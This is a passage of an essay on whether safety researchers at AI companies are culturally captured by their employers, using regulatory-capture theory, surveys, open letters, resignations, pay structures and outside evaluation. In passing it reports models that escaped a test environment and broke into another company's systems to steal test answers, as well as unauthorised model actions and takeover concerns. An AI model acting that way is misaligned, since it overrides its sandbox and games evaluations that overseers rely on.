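In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter (2014) points out that an agency's decisions can match an industry's wishes without capture, for example because the industry's interests coincide with the public's. Carpenter and Moss hold claims of cultural capture to the same strict definition as claims of any other kind of capture, so a motive isn't enough to prove it. If a man quarrels with his father days before the father is murdered, the police should investigate him, but a court shouldn't convict him because of the quarrel alone.

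Close relationships with an industry aren't enough to establish capture either. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's volume, the political scientist Philip Wallach summarises Christopher Carrigan's study of the offshore inspectors' agency. Some of the agency's officials took bribes and excessive gifts from the companies they regulated. But Carrigan found broad public support for its policy of putting energy production first, which critics had blamed on capture. The agency might have chosen that policy even if its inspectors had had no ties to the industry.

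Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines until the late 1970s, comes closest to meeting their standard. The economist Gary Becker wrote on the blog he shared with Posner that the board approved no new interstate airline in almost 40 years, and that many entered the market once it was gone. Even so, Carpenter and Moss consider the proof incomplete. The board's outlook was also reversible. Wallach recounts research by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, who found that the heads of the commissions under attack came to accept their critics' arguments and began to dismantle the rules themselves.

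Abolishing the board let outsiders check what it had been preventing. A safety team's record is harder to check. If the team approved every model for five years and nothing terrible happened, the models may have been safe, or the team may have been lenient and lucky.

To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, an investigator would also have to show that the company meant to change its safety staff's views in its own favour. Some such intention would be easy to show, because nearly every employer wants its staff to believe in their work. Showing that the company wanted them to overlook danger would be much harder. Kwak told ProMarket that he thinks of cultural capture more as an outcome than as a strategy, so he would include unplanned cases. His approach is better for preventing harm, because a dangerous model is no safer when its reviewer's bias was unintended, but Carpenter and Moss's is fairer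 when somebody accuses a company of wrongdoing.

Posner objects to the concept of capture itself. In *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974), he saw significant weaknesses in capture theory and the research behind it, although he thought the economists' version was the most promising. Forty years later, in a passage that Wallach quotes, he wondered whether people should stop using the term for the sake of clarity. The early theorists had studied agencies that ran something like a cartel for an industry, whereas disputes about newer agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency, are mostly about how strict they should be.

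Posner (2011), in *Capture Theory and the Financial Crisis*, calls capture real but defines it as turning an agency into a tool against an industry's competitors. He blames the crisis on government mistakes: the Federal Reserve kept interest rates too low, the banking agencies didn't notice the housing bubble, and deregulation went too far. Officials can make such mistakes without being captured, and a safety team can misjudge a model simply because the problem is hard.

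But this leaves open Kwak's main question of why regulators' mistakes so often favoured banks. If a safety team's errors were independent and equally likely in either direction, at least 15 out of 20 would underestimate the danger only about 2% of the time. A result like that would need explaining, but capture wouldn't be the only possible explanation, because a single faulty test could cause all 15 errors.

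Wallach worries instead that accusations of capture can end a debate unfairly, because they let people question their opponents' good faith while appearing to do neutral science. He thinks that under Kwak's theory, someone who wants strict financial rules can discuss them rationally, but someone who wants looser ones must have fallen under the industry's influence. Safety insiders could face the same treatment. Critics can attribute an insider's defense of her company to her colleagues' influence, but the same critics may believe her if she attacks it.

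One can avoid this by separating arguments from testimony. If a safety researcher gives reasons that outsiders can check, outsiders should check them, whoever employs her. If she asks them to trust tests they can't see, they can fairly consider who pays her and who she spends time with. The same goes for the companies' critics, who also have employers, friends and reputations.

### What each explanation predicts

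A single observation rarely shows why a researcher's views match her company's, so it helps to compare her views at several points in her career. If colleagues' influence is the cause, her views should change gradually after she joins, and change most if she works closely with product teams. If money is the cause, researchers' views should vary with how much they stand to gain, even within a team. If selection is the cause, she should agree with the company from her first day and her views should change little afterwards.

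Restricted speech means that a researcher keeps her real views to herself because of confidentiality agreements or fear for her career. Her public statements may change as soon as she joins the company, while her private views stay the same. Detecting this would require anonymous answers as well as public ones.

Researchers' views after they leave a company are especially informative about whether they were captured or persuaded by evidence. Suppose the two explanations start out equally likely, and 60% of captured researchers would drift back towards their old views within two years of leaving, compared with 20% of persuaded ones. A researcher who drifts back then has a 75% probability of having been captured. But people who leave are often those who already disagreed, so their later views may be weak evidence about the colleagues who stayed. Some also keep their shares or remain bound by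 confidentiality agreements.

More contact with outsiders can also help to separate the explanations, provided one knows whether the outsiders offered new evidence. If they did, a researcher who changes her mind may have been right to. If she moves towards their views without new evidence, social influence is more likely. Several causes can operate at once, so the predictions describe what each would do on its own.

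| Explanation | On joining | Across roles in one company | After leaving | When outside contact increases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural capture | Views change gradually as ties to colleagues form | Most change among those closest to product teams and executives | Slow drift towards the views of new colleagues | Views move towards the outsiders', even without new evidence |
| Material interest | Views change when pay or equity is agreed | Most change among those with most to gain | Views change once the financial stake ends, but not while she keeps her shares | Little change while the stake stays the same |
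| Selection | Agreement is already there, with little change later | Roles differ from the start, because they attract different people | Little change; those who leave already disagreed more | Little change |
| Persuasion by evidence | Views change after she sees confidential results | Most change among those who see the results, whatever their team | Views last until new evidence appears | Views change only if outsiders bring new evidence; outsiders who see the results also move towards the company's view |
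| Restricted speech | Public statements change at once, private views don't | Most caution among those with most to lose by speaking | Open criticism once she is free to speak | More candour with outsiders she trusts, little change in public |

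## What safety staff have said and done

Nobody appears to have published a survey that follows the same safety researchers for years. The available evidence on why safety researchers agree with their employers comes from open letters, essays and resignation posts by individuals, and surveys that happen to include some company employees.

Much of what safety staff have said concerns how dangerous they think AI is, which is a poor measure of whether their views have converged with their employer's. Anthropic's leaders say openly that AI could be catastrophic, so an employee who says the same is agreeing with them. Staff views on the arguments for building AI despite the danger are more informative.

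### Surveys by employer

The clearest difference between employers appears in a small interview study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers whether AI would take over AI research and then improve itself faster and faster. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. Most of the current company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research. Academics more often expected major obstacles, and the former employees were divided. Participants said their colleagues tended to think as they did.

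The interviewees had several explanations for the divide. Some attributed it to selection, saying that believers leave universities for the companies. Some pointed to culture, since company leaders encouraged such discussions, while an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One former employee stressed experience, saying that people inside had watched sceptical predictions fail year after year. Sceptics replied that the companies have reason to exaggerate because they need to impress investors. Field and colleagues spoke to each person only once, so they couldn't tell which explanation was right.

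If academics also feel pressure to conform, they aren't a neutral baseline for measuring how far company staff's views have shifted. The view common inside the companies also makes AI look more dangerous, since 20 of the 25 interviewees ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The sample was far from random, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, 25 accepted, and ten of those 25 had been found through personal networks and recommendations.

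Larger studies have found smaller gaps. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared employees of AI companies with economists, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year. People disagreed much more within groups than between them.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI experts called LEAP. In its first three rounds, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists differed significantly in 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance would produce about 20. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for leading AI companies, and the questions were mostly about abilities and economic effects. In a later round that asked about catastrophe, the median expert gave a 10% chance, assuming rapid progress,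 that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The published summary doesn't compare answers by employer.

Other surveys have too few company staff or categories that are too broad. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, nine of whom worked at frontier AI companies. If three of those nine held some opinion, the share among similar staff could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 70%. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, and that the figure was similar in universities and industry. But most researchers in industry don't work at a frontier company. An older survey, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, marked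 which respondents came from OpenAI, but nobody gave DeepMind as their employer.

None of these surveys isolates safety staff at AI companies. One that did would also need to compare them with the right outsiders. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). His estimate is far more pessimistic than that of LEAP's median expert. But in February 2026, 59 prominent people who work on existential risk gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Hubinger may be no more worried than they are, although his figure is only a lower bound and covers a much shorter period.

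AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, has invited employees of six companies to take an anonymous survey about raising concerns. It promises not to compare or rank the companies, so nobody can help their employer by giving flattering answers. That should make the answers more honest, but it also means the results won't show whether staff at one company have become more reluctant to object than staff at another.

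### Carlsmith before and after joining

Joe Carlsmith's views are unusually well documented because he published them shortly before he started at Anthropic in November 2025. He had spent almost seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the risks of advanced AI.

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and thought Anthropic might play an important part in such a disaster. He thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The best plan he knew of was either to get lucky or to have weaker AI systems solve the safety problem in time. He wanted countries and companies to coordinate so that nobody built superintelligence until people understood much better how to do it safely.

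But he already accepted the central argument for Anthropic's existence. He thought the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence was that somebody else might build it otherwise. He also thought Anthropic was probably good for the world, because a frontier company can set norms for its industry and publish evidence of danger in its own models. He felt worse when he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic, though he noted that one should also imagine what its staff would be doing instead. He held these views before he joined, so his agreement is due to selection.

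Carlsmith thought Anthropic might be an echo chamber and could distort his views. He had published his beliefs and planned to stay in touch with people who held a variety of other views. Under the terms he agreed to, Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He tells its communications staff about forthcoming writing on AI. If he couldn't write publicly as much as he wanted, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

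He declined to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he saw no strong reason to distrust his future conclusions. This is fair, since a person who rules out being persuaded can't learn from colleagues. But it means outsiders will have to judge any change in his views by the reasons he gives for it.

In March 2026 he published an essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. In July he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement by employees of AI companies, and linked to the essay as a detailed account of his views, according to a copy of the signatures and comments by akrolsmir (2026). After eight months at Anthropic, he still publicly supported having the ability to slow AI down. This counts against rapid capture and against the idea that the company had silenced him.

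It is a weak test, though, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the same statement. Carlsmith had earlier gone further by supporting the right kind of global prohibition on superintelligence. A stronger test would use one of the views on which he expected to differ from his colleagues. He thought he was substantially more worried than the typical Anthropic employee about AI systems pursuing goals of their own, and that he might favour more regulation. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the AI race on its own, and wished he were more confident that the company would do so. If he came to think that this time was further off, readers could ask what he had learned that changed his mind.

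### Two researchers who left OpenAI

Jan Leike worked at OpenAI for more than three years and helped lead its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. When OpenAI announced the team in 2023, it promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Leike resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI later told US senators that the promise had always covered safety work across the company rather than a single team.

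Despite years of daily contact, high status and valuable shares at OpenAI, Leike did not accept how the company treated safety. But he joined Anthropic the same month he left, and continued to believe that safety researchers should work at the companies building the most capable models. Critics who think capture mainly produces this belief would still consider him captured.

Another researcher, who had worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, used to think that safety researchers did more good by persuading colleagues privately, but later came to think they should speak out. The researcher recalled a vague fear of talking publicly while at OpenAI, though in hindsight there was often nothing concrete to be afraid of. At one point the researcher hardly cared whether they stayed or left, yet still feared being fired for making people angry. This account fits restricted speech better than a change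 of belief, although people's memories of an old job can change along with their views of it.

### Open letters

Signing a letter is better evidence of disagreement when the signer risks something. Employees of AI companies have signed at least four notable letters since 2024, and the companies' leaders reacted very differently to them.

| Letter | Request | Signatories from AI companies | Position of the companies |
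| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Right to warn", June 2024 | Freedom for staff to criticise their companies and warn about risks | 13 current and former employees | OpenAI said that staff already had ways to raise concerns |
| Letter on California's SB 1047, September 2024 | That the governor sign a bill requiring safety measures for the largest models | More than 100 current and former employees | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill; Anthropic cautiously favoured the final version |
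| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Several from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | No frontier company endorsed it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | US support for an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development | 1,134 in an early count, later more than 1,300 | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

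By far the most people signed when executives agreed with the request. Fear of managers might explain this, but many people may also have signed because the events of summer 2026 had made them more worried. That July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test.

Eleven of the 13 people who signed the "right to warn" letter were current or former OpenAI employees. Only four still worked there, out of a staff of more than a thousand, and all four signed anonymously. The signatories wanted staff to be free to criticise their companies, so the letter doesn't show what the rest of OpenAI's staff thought about the danger. Two of the named signatories, Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, also signed the 2026 statement, by then as employees of Google and Anthropic. Working at a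 frontier company evidently hasn't stopped them from signing such letters, though the 2026 statement was much safer to sign.

Signing the letter about SB 1047 was harder at some companies than at others. An OpenAI employee who signed it publicly opposed the company's position, while an Anthropic employee was roughly in line with a company that had decided the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Some signatories had already left their companies, and the rest were a small minority of the five companies' AI staff, who already numbered in the thousands. The governor vetoed the bill.

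The 2025 superintelligence statement was the only one of the four that asked for a halt to what the companies were trying to do. The Center for AI Safety reported that the statement had over 50,000 signatories, but few of them are known to work at frontier companies. The number of employees who signed isn't a good measure of how many agreed. Carlsmith, for example, supported a suitable prohibition but hadn't signed because he wanted to think more about the requirement for strong public support.

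Before the 2026 statement, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind had said it would be a shock if more than 50 company employees publicly asked the world to shut down every AI company, including their own employer. Far more people signed the 2026 statement because it asked for much less. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signatories and said they didn't want a pause.

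In akrolsmir's copy of the list, 533 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI each had thousands of employees by then, so a sizeable minority had signed. Google's parent company had about 190,000 employees, most of whom didn't work on AI. The list also included recruiters and salespeople, and we can't tell from it what share of safety staff signed. Willison later counted 1,324 signatories.

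Seventy people added comments to the early version, and these express a wider range of views than the statement. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams had to sprint to prevent new risks every few months and would eventually meet problems that needed more time. Another Anthropic employee thought the pace was not yet dangerous. Some of the harshest comments came from people outside safety teams. An operations manager at Anthropic called the industry's course "insane and suicidal" without international governance. A Google employee worried that the company was making catastrophe more likely by contributing to the race.

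Executives signed too, so the agreement may partly reflect a shift in their views towards those of the safety staff. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a need to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later wrote that racing ahead at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi thought the support for the letter was itself a reason for hope. Safety staff may have persuaded the executives, or both groups may have reacted to the same alarming events.

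However, an executive can support the statement without giving up the main argument for building frontier AI. If no company can safely slow down alone, each can keep going until governments arrange for all of them to slow down together. One Anthropic signatory wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does," which may well be true but is also what each company already believed.

### Resigning, and agreeing without resigning

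Jacob Coxon signed the statement in July 2026 and resigned from Anthropic in early September. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In his resignation post, he said neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not really grasped the stakes, whereas Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected rivals to be less careful. He urged other researchers to consider whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

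Coxon's account of Anthropic describes a belief that could keep worried people in their jobs. But he was not a safety researcher, and someone who has just resigned over an argument is unlikely to describe its supporters charitably. His career also shows that researchers can hear the argument every day and still reject it.

Some safety staff have resigned as well. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse Anthropic of specific wrongdoing. Nolan notes that several researchers have resigned publicly in recent years,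 and that most of the criticism has targeted OpenAI.

These resignations show that capture isn't universal, but they are weak evidence of how common it is. The companies employ many thousands of people, and most of those who leave don't explain why in public. If the staff least persuaded by the company's views leave first, as the tougher Australian nursing-home inspectors tended to, those who remain will agree with the company more on average.

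Two senior safety researchers at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's warning but stayed at the company. Hubinger added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Sam Marks, who had earlier defended safety research at companies against Ngo's criticism, said that AI developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He thought researchers could only nudge AI systems towards better behaviour with the methods they had.

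Marks and Hubinger wrote this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing at the time that safety and capability did not inherently conflict. A researcher who cared mainly about the share price would probably have kept quiet. The posts are therefore evidence against the simplest version of material capture, and against the idea that Anthropic's staff can't speak openly about danger. But Anthropic's reputation depends on candour about danger, so such posts may have harmed the two researchers less than they would have elsewhere.

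All three men think the danger is grave, but only Coxon left. Hubinger and Marks could have stayed without having been captured. Coxon's research helped to train more capable models, while they work on making models safer. They could reasonably believe that their own work reduces the risk even if the company as a whole increases it. Showing that their employer had changed their minds would require evidence that they once rejected that reasoning.

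Marks also said that employees' concern increased with seniority. One would expect the reverse if time at an AI company usually made people complacent. But senior people at Anthropic often joined early, when the company was small and recruited many people who were already worried. New staff may also learn to worry from their managers. Greater concern among senior staff could come from selection, Anthropic's culture or better information.

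### Defending a looser promise

Safety staff have also defended their companies' decisions to loosen earlier commitments. In 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models' abilities. The 2026 revision no longer required Anthropic to pause alone in every such case. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors continued.

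Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, had made a fuller argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. Speaking only for himself, he said that whether he would pause depended on more than a model's capabilities. If there were strong evidence that a very capable model wasn't trying to take over, he saw no good reason to stop. If a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would want no part in developing it. He said the hard cases were in between, when nobody could tell whether a model was able to take over or wanted to.

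In those cases, Karnofsky thought the main question was what a pause would achieve. It might convince governments and rivals that the danger was real, or they might laugh and carry on. He said he couldn't specify in advance a test result at which he would stop. In 2024, before he joined Anthropic, he had argued for "if-then commitments" in an article for the Carnegie Endowment. Under such a commitment, a company specifies which safeguards a model would need if it had certain abilities, and delays the model if those safeguards aren't ready.

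The two positions don't necessarily conflict, because someone can want companies to make such commitments and still doubt that one company should keep them alone. But his emphasis moved from rules set in advance towards case-by-case judgement, and his employer later moved the same way. Experience of applying the rules may have persuaded him, or he may have come to see the problem as a company does. His career makes either explanation hard to test, because he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had close ties to the company long before he worked there.

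Anthropic already had competitors when it made the 2023 promise, so competition alone can't explain why it dropped the promise in 2026. A better defence would be that it had hoped others would adopt similar limits, and too few did. Outsiders can check how many others adopted such limits.

The length and cost of a pause also matter. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause some training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, without waiting for a treaty. These brief pauses show that a company can stop some training for a while on its own, but they don't refute the claim that a long pause would mostly help rivals. Anyone defending the looser promise should specify whether they mean a short pause or a long one.

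### Handing decisions to AI

Some influential people in AI don't mind whether humans stay in charge, though handing control of society to AI is not part of the employer's outlook. The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed researchers at frontier companies off the record, described such people to Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. One man at a conference workshop told Sun he worried that "the monkeys", meaning humans, would still be running things. Another was more interested in what AI systems would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. Sun did not think this view was common inside the companies.

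These conversations are weak evidence of capture. Sun kept the speakers anonymous, so we can't tell whether they worked on safety, whether an AI company employed them, or whether their views had changed. An employee who held such a view might have learned it from colleagues, since a company's informal culture can differ from its public statements.

She might also have picked it up at conferences or from friends at other companies. Comparing one company's employees with another's would then miss the influence, because both groups would share it.

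### Why silence is weak evidence

Most safety staff have never publicly criticised their employers, and until 2024 OpenAI gave its former employees a strong reason not to. Vox reported in May of that year that OpenAI's exit agreements barred them from ever criticising the company or disclosing that they had agreed to this. People who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed this would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

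Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that the threat should not have been in its documents. The company released former employees from the terms, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. It was still uncertain whether critics would be able to sell their shares, because OpenAI was a private company and staff could usually sell only at events it organised. When US senators asked it to give up any power to exclude critics from those sales, it repeated that it had never cancelled earned shares. Anthropic had also included non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, but said in 2024 that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

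A former OpenAI employee who said nothing before May 2024 may therefore have agreed with the company or been protecting most of their savings. The terms applied only to people who had left, but current employees have their salaries and careers to consider, as well as less formal rules.

The DeepMind safety researcher who doubted that even 50 colleagues would call for a shutdown described how those rules work. Large companies allow interviews by employees they trust not to produce damaging headlines, and their communications departments often insist on the right to edit podcasts. An employee who repeatedly said alarming things would probably lose permission to speak to the media. The researcher thought listeners should never assume that someone representing a large company was fully speaking their mind.

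A critic replied that cheerful interviews about technical progress misled the public into thinking scientists had the danger under control. The critic argued that researchers who thought the race was reckless should say so whenever they spoke publicly, and should consider leaving if their company wouldn't allow it. The DeepMind researcher thought internal memos would change more minds than public statements, because most safety researchers have no public profile and their colleagues wouldn't notice what they said outside. On this view, researchers who seem silent to outsiders may be arguing constantly at work.

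Silence under such conditions is weak evidence of what staff think, as an invented example shows. Suppose 40% of a company's safety staff privately oppose a release, but only one in 20 of those opponents would say so publicly. If a researcher says nothing, the probability that she opposes the release falls only from 40% to about 39%. If four in five opponents would speak up, her silence would lower it to about 12%. Silence is therefore much stronger evidence of agreement where staff can speak freely, but outsiders seldom know how freely they can speak.

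In the early copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatures, 267 of the 1,134 people, nearly a quarter, were anonymous, even though chief scientists and a chief executive had signed under their own names. Some may have wanted to avoid harassment or government attention rather than trouble at work. But if that many people hid their names on a statement their own employers endorsed, more would probably do so on one their employers disagreed with.

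## What could reduce capture, and what has been tried

OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' shares soon after the press revealed it. Such a change lets people say what they already think, but it does little about the friendships, admiration and shared assumptions that may have influenced their thinking. Kwak doubts that anyone could or should remove these from regulation, because they come from people working together. He asks how one would stop a regulator from wanting to get along with someone she keeps meeting. Most of his suggestions are measures against material capture that might also weaken cultural capture. For example, he thinks prosecuting bankers, where the facts justified it, could have reduced the prestige of finance.

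### A stronger profession

Governments often use cooling-off periods and rotation to keep officials and auditors from getting too close to the companies they examine. American law, for example, generally imposes a one-year cooling-off period on an examiner who led a bank's supervision, who cannot work for that bank during the year after leaving the agency. Rotation replaces people before they get too comfortable. American audit firms must change the lead partner on a listed company's audit every five years.

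Veltrop and de Haan tested neither policy, but their survey of Dutch supervisors gives some reason to expect little from them. Supervisors who identified with finance tended to have worked in it earlier, and a ban on later jobs can't undo that. They also identified with the sector as a whole, so assigning them to a different bank wouldn't change that. An agency could stop hiring from the industry, but about half the supervisors at the Dutch authorities came from it and brought expertise the agencies needed. The gain would also be tiny, because the indirect link from years in finance, through identification, to worse performance was small.

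Professional identity made more difference. Among supervisors who identified strongly with their profession, those who also identified with finance had hardly lower performance ratings. But the survey doesn't show whether an agency could strengthen that identity in people who lack it. Cooling-off periods may also work better elsewhere, since Australian nursing-home inspectors who hoped for a job in the industry did sympathise with it more.

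A cooling-off period could apply to people who move between AI companies and the institutes that evaluate them, but it wouldn't separate a safety researcher from the industry while she still works in it. Her company could rotate her to review a different product team every year or two. She would lose the benefit of what she had learned about the previous team's models, and she would still have the same employer and shares. A year's secondment to a government institute would change more of her surroundings, but the company would lose her for that year and might worry about its secrets.

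A doctor or an accountant who defies her employer can appeal to a professional body with its own code, entrance exams and power to expel people. AI safety has almost nothing like this. The field is young, and people enter it from computer science, physics or philosophy without common training. They haven't agreed on what counts as safe enough, so a professional body would struggle to judge when someone had fallen short. Much of the best evidence is secret, and many of the senior people who might set up such a body work for the AI companies.

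The closest thing AI researchers have to a professional code is the 2018 code of the Association for Computing Machinery, an international society of computing professionals. Under it, members should take extraordinary care over risks in machine learning systems, and may have to blow the whistle if their leaders don't act. But nobody has to join the society to work in AI, so expulsion would do a researcher little harm. Some proposals are for outside auditors. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, for example, wants a code of conduct, a training curriculum and eventually a certificate for people who audit automated systems.

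Licensing safety researchers would keep out some able people in a field that changes every few months, and it might turn current methods into fixed rules. A body run mostly by company staff could also spread the companies' outlook through the profession. A short voluntary code would be a first step with fewer drawbacks. Reminding auditors of their profession's standards affected their judgement in several experiments, so a company could ask a random half of its reviewers to read such a code before assessing a model. If those reviewers found more real problems, the code would be worth keeping. If they only raised more false alarms, the code would have had the effect that Burt feared among internal auditors.

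### A third party at the table

In 1991, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed tripartism as a remedy for one-sided contact. An outside group would have access to the same information as the regulator, take part in its negotiations with firms, and have the right to act on violations the regulator let pass. The regulator would then meet someone who wanted strict enforcement as often as it met the industry. The outside group might also become too friendly with firms, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted several groups to compete for the role.

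Access is of little use to a group that can't afford to keep attending. Kwak gives the example of Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition of hundreds of progressive organisations that took part in the congressional debate over new financial rules in 2009 and 2010. It stayed involved when the agencies began to write the detailed rules, but the banks and other large companies could send far more people. An official public advocate avoids this problem because the government pays her to attend. Many American states employ one to argue for households when a utility wants to raise its prices. She needs protection from the politicians who appoint her, and she may become friendly with the utility's lawyers after years of hearings.

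At an AI company, full tripartism would put an outside group in the meetings that decide on a release and let it sue the company for breaking its own safety framework. Companies have given outsiders some access, but no enforcement powers. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, allowed the state's attorney general to seek penalties from a large developer that broke its published framework, but didn't give outside groups the same power.

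Giving outside observers enforcement powers might make their access less useful. Staff who know that an observer can sue may write less down and settle difficult questions before she arrives. A company could reduce this problem by letting one group attend its meetings and leaving enforcement to another body, which would receive the first group's findings.

### People with a duty to disagree

An outsider with full access can still share the industry's assumptions and miss the same dangers. In 2011 the law professors Brett McDonnell and Daniel Schwarcz wrote about "regulatory contrarians", people with an official role in questioning how an agency does its job. Kwak thinks independent devil's advocates inside an agency could force regulators to defend their positions with evidence, and so rely less on a banker's prestige or their trust in him.

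Kwak cites some experimental support for this, a study by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff in which people played the plaintiff or the defendant in a legal dispute. People in these roles usually think a fair judge would favour their own side. When participants had to list the weaknesses of their own case, this bias disappeared and they found it easier to settle. But they could find those weaknesses in the case file, whereas someone who thinks house prices can't fall everywhere at once won't list that danger, however honestly she tries.

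A contrarian therefore helps most if she has learned to think about the subject differently. Kwak also suggests hiring regulators from a wider range of backgrounds. A safety team of machine learning researchers might add someone who has investigated plane crashes or run a hospital. She would raise some naive objections, which her colleagues would have to spend time answering.

The contrarian also needs a right to a response. Raghuram Rajan gave his warning at the Federal Reserve's main conference, to the people best placed to act on it, and they were free to ignore it. A company could require whoever approves a release to respond in writing to the strongest case against it, and later compare both documents with what happened. Anthropic has had something close to an official contrarian since 2024, when it set up a team under Evan Hubinger to look for flaws in its own alignment methods. But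 the team's members are employees and probably share many of their colleagues' assumptions. Having such a team may also lead other employees to think that objecting isn't their job.

### Paying safety staff in cash

Paying safety researchers in cash instead of shares would remove one direct reason for them to hope that a model is safe. Suppose a researcher earns $300,000 a year in salary and $500,000 in shares, and has built up shares worth $2 million. If she finds a fault that cuts the share price by a fifth, she loses $400,000. If the company had paid her $800,000 a year in cash instead, she would lose nothing from the finding. In both cases, she would lose $800,000 a year if the company dismissed her for insisting on the finding. A guarantee of one or two years' pay after dismissal would reduce that loss.

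In Bénabou's model, taking equity away from a team that already denies bad news doesn't make it realistic again, so a company should offer cash instead of equity when people join. Even then, a researcher without shares would spend her days with colleagues who have them. Cash pay probably makes most sense for the few people whose recommendation can hold up a release. They would give up a great deal of money if the company did well, and some of the best candidates would refuse. A researcher paid in cash would also lose the chance to show that she is arguing against her own financial interest.

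No frontier AI company is known to require its safety staff to give up equity. However, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement for outside evaluators and says they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. If equity can distort an evaluator's judgement of a model, it can also distort an employee's. Treating the two groups differently is still understandable, since outsiders are supposed to be independent and employees mostly aren't.

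### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. He gave as an example METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. He compared such evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, an awkward precedent because Beim and Segarra had described supervisors of this kind at the New York Fed. Anthropic said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or rivals. Evaluators would see the evidence and tell the public their conclusions.

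METR's first large assessment under this kind of access examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the METR staff didn't ask to try unreleased models themselves, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests, though it gave them more access than they had expected.

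Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The team guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

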